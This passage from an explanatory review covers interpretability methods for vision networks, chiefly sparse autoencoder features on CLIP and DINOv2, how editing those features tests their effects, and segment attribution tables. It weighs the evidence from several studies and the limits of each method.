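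When a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation on them in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested whether this makes concepts more coherent by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. Accuracy rose from 61% to 67% for non-experts and from 70% to 75% for experts, although the experts' improvement could be due to chance. People could therefore recognise the groups, but the test did not check whether the network uses them.

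### Changing a feature and measuring the effect

Recent work on vision models often uses sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained them on DINOv2 and on CLIP, which learned from images and captions. For a patch's activations $x$, the autoencoder computes feature strengths $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

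$$f = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, with a penalty that keeps most feature strengths at zero. The autoencoder for CLIP had 24,576 features for a list of 768 activations.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so using it in place of the original activations would change more than the chosen feature. Stevens and colleagues avoid this by adding the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, back after the edit. If the strength of feature $k$ changes from $f_k$ to $f'_k$, the new activations are

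$$x' = \hat{x}' + e = x + (f'_k - f_k)\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for that feature. Only the chosen feature's direction changes, and the rest of the network then runs as usual.

When Stevens and colleagues reduced a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, the model's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They also suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. A classifier that labels each patch then replaced "sand" with "earth" and "water" but hardly changed its labels elsewhere. Editing a feature can test the effect of colour separately from shape and texture, whereas masking the bird's wing would have removed all three. However, the researchers chose these examples through an interactive tool, so the examples don't show how often such edits work.

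Larger counts suggest that only a minority of features are easy to control. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that 1,322 of 12,000 features in CLIP met its threshold for being steerable, and that about 100 were perfectly steerable.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) measured the effects of suppressing features across a test set, using a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten categories. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on the other categories. But the autoencoder worked on the network's last layer before the class scores, where a "church" feature is almost the same thing as the answer "church". The drop in accuracy is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show which parts or properties of a church matter.

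Suppressing a "tower" feature was more informative. It made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, but hardly affected its recognition of churches. Flovik suggests that the network has other evidence for churches, such as stained glass and steeples. Switching off a feature, like masking a region, can fail to reveal its influence when another can replace it.

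Flovik's edits also affect more than the selected feature. They change the weight from activation $j$ to class $i$ as follows:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max\big(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|\big)$$

Here $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to activation $j$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Other features that use the same activations lose influence too. This probably doesn't explain the church result, because an edit along the feature's own direction also reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero.

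*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two experiments to separate the effect of an image region from the effect of a feature. One blurs the image around the patch where a feature is active and compares the effect with that of blurring a random region. The other suppresses the feature inside the model without changing the image. Blurring a wing also damages every other feature computed from those pixels, so only the second experiment isolates the chosen feature.

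### Finding out what a feature means

Even a feature with a clear effect can be hard to identify. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found features that had different meanings but were active in nearly the same places on nearly the same images, so a map of activity isn't enough to distinguish them. For instance, one could represent the presence of a pattern and another its density.

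Gu and colleagues strengthen or weaken a feature, then use a separate trained decoder to turn the edited activations back into a picture. One feature seemed to represent pale tail feathers, but it might also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail bright white, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

The researchers tested such explanations by giving them to a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and asking it which of two similar images activated the feature more. They used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and vision model. The table shows its accuracy for DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. Guessing would give 50%.

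| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activity | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Images with high and low activity | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures helped in seven of the eight combinations tested, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Adding images with low activity helped much more. The weak results for written descriptions suggest that a short name such as "tail feathers" leaves out a lot, although the pairs were deliberately difficult.

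The edited pictures also depend on the decoder. Edits changed the target feature in the intended direction 87.0% of the time for features of the class token, but only 64.4% of the time for features of single patches. These experiments measure the feature's own response, not a class score, so they help show what a feature represents but not whether a classifier uses it.

### Is the mismatch gone?

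Feature-based methods solve part of the problem, because they can separate colour, texture and shape in the same pixels and don't need a segmentation that matches the network's features. But people still choose the units of explanation, now inside the network, and must decide which layer to use. Achtibat and colleagues say they picked layers arbitrarily for their illustrations, while Fel and colleagues warn that the layer critically affects which concepts appear. An early layer may contain edges and colours, and a late one something close to the final answer.

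Researchers must also choose how many features the autoencoder learns. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a method that uses sparse features to improve CLIP's classifications gave nearly the same accuracy across a fourfold range of autoencoder sizes and an eightfold range of sparsity, so task performance may give little guidance on this choice. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with concepts that people had labelled, and checked the matches with pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute. Autoencoders of moderate size did best. This is a sensible way to find features that people can understand, but it favours features that fit human categories and gives no credit for a useful feature without a human name.

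The data don't always determine the features either. In the fur and grass example, suppose the only crops gave $(2, 2, 3)$ and $(4, 3, 3)$, which both mix fur and grass. CRAFT could reproduce them exactly using either "fur" and "grass" or the two mixtures as its concepts. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their factorisation may not be unique, though their results varied little between runs. They add that some concepts are hard to name and that choosing a name can introduce confirmation bias.

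The patch where a feature is active need not be the one that caused the activity, so showing where a feature is active brings back the original saliency problem. Attention moves information between patches, as it did with the outlier tokens. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* tested this by adding patches to a blank image. The patches with the highest attribution scores for a feature restored its activity better than the patches where it had been most active. Some features in late layers were as abstract as "three", which has no obvious outline. Finding what caused a feature's activity therefore requires an attribution map for the feature instead of the class, which again means choosing parts of the image and a way to remove them.

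The features also leave something out. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the activations, $v^\top x$. Replacing $x$ with its reconstruction plus the error gives

$$v^\top x = \sum_k f_k\, v^\top w_k + v^\top b_{\text{dec}} + v^\top e$$

The terms add up exactly to the score, and each feature has its own term, but the last term comes from the reconstruction error and not from any feature. If the score is 10, and the features contribute 7 and the constant 1, then the remaining 2 are unexplained. Adding the error back after editing a feature ensures that the edit is the only change to the activations, but we still don't know what the error contains. A small reconstruction error is only partly reassuring, because the class score may depend strongly on what is missing.

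People also have to choose between new units and those the network already has. CRP uses the network's own filters, so it has no reconstruction error. Stevens and colleagues object that a neuron can encode several concepts and a concept can span several neurons.

Evidence from CLIP favours sparse autoencoder features over neurons. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons in one layer, and found that the features could steer the model towards about 550 of 5,000 concepts and the neurons towards about 50. The best neurons were as effective as the features, but effective neurons were much rarer. An autoencoder usually has many more features than a layer has neurons, which may account for some of the difference.

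### Keeping the parts that people can name

Segment Attribution Tables are a compromise for people who want explanations in familiar terms. The method, from *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, takes an ordinary saliency map and uses segmentation software to find named parts, such as a zebra's eyes, mane and hooves. The score of part $i$ is the average over its pixels:

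$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|} \sum_{p \in M_i} A_p$$

Here $M_i$ is the set of pixels in the part and $A_p$ is the saliency score of pixel $p$. The method ranks the parts by the absolute value of this average and combines the rankings from many images. A watermark can therefore appear as one row in the table even if it is in different corners of different images.

The researchers tested this by adding watermarks to some of the zebra photographs used to train networks to tell zebras from horses. When 15% or more of the zebras had a watermark, it stood out clearly in the table. Accuracy was similar on images with and without watermarks until more than 25% of the zebras were marked. All the networks were tested on the same marked images, so the watermark's visibility alone can't explain why its rank rose with the number of marked training images. As in the experiments with cats and dogs, though,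 an auditor with a single network would have nothing to compare it with.

The table can only contain parts that someone thought to include. For ordinary photographs, the researchers asked ChatGPT for twelve typical parts of each category and edited its suggestions. For the zebra test, they replaced "neck" with "watermark" because they already knew what to look for. Averaging the scores within a part can also hide an influence when positive and negative scores cancel. The table ranked a Chihuahua's eyes as the most important part, but it didn't show whether the network had used their colour, size or shape.
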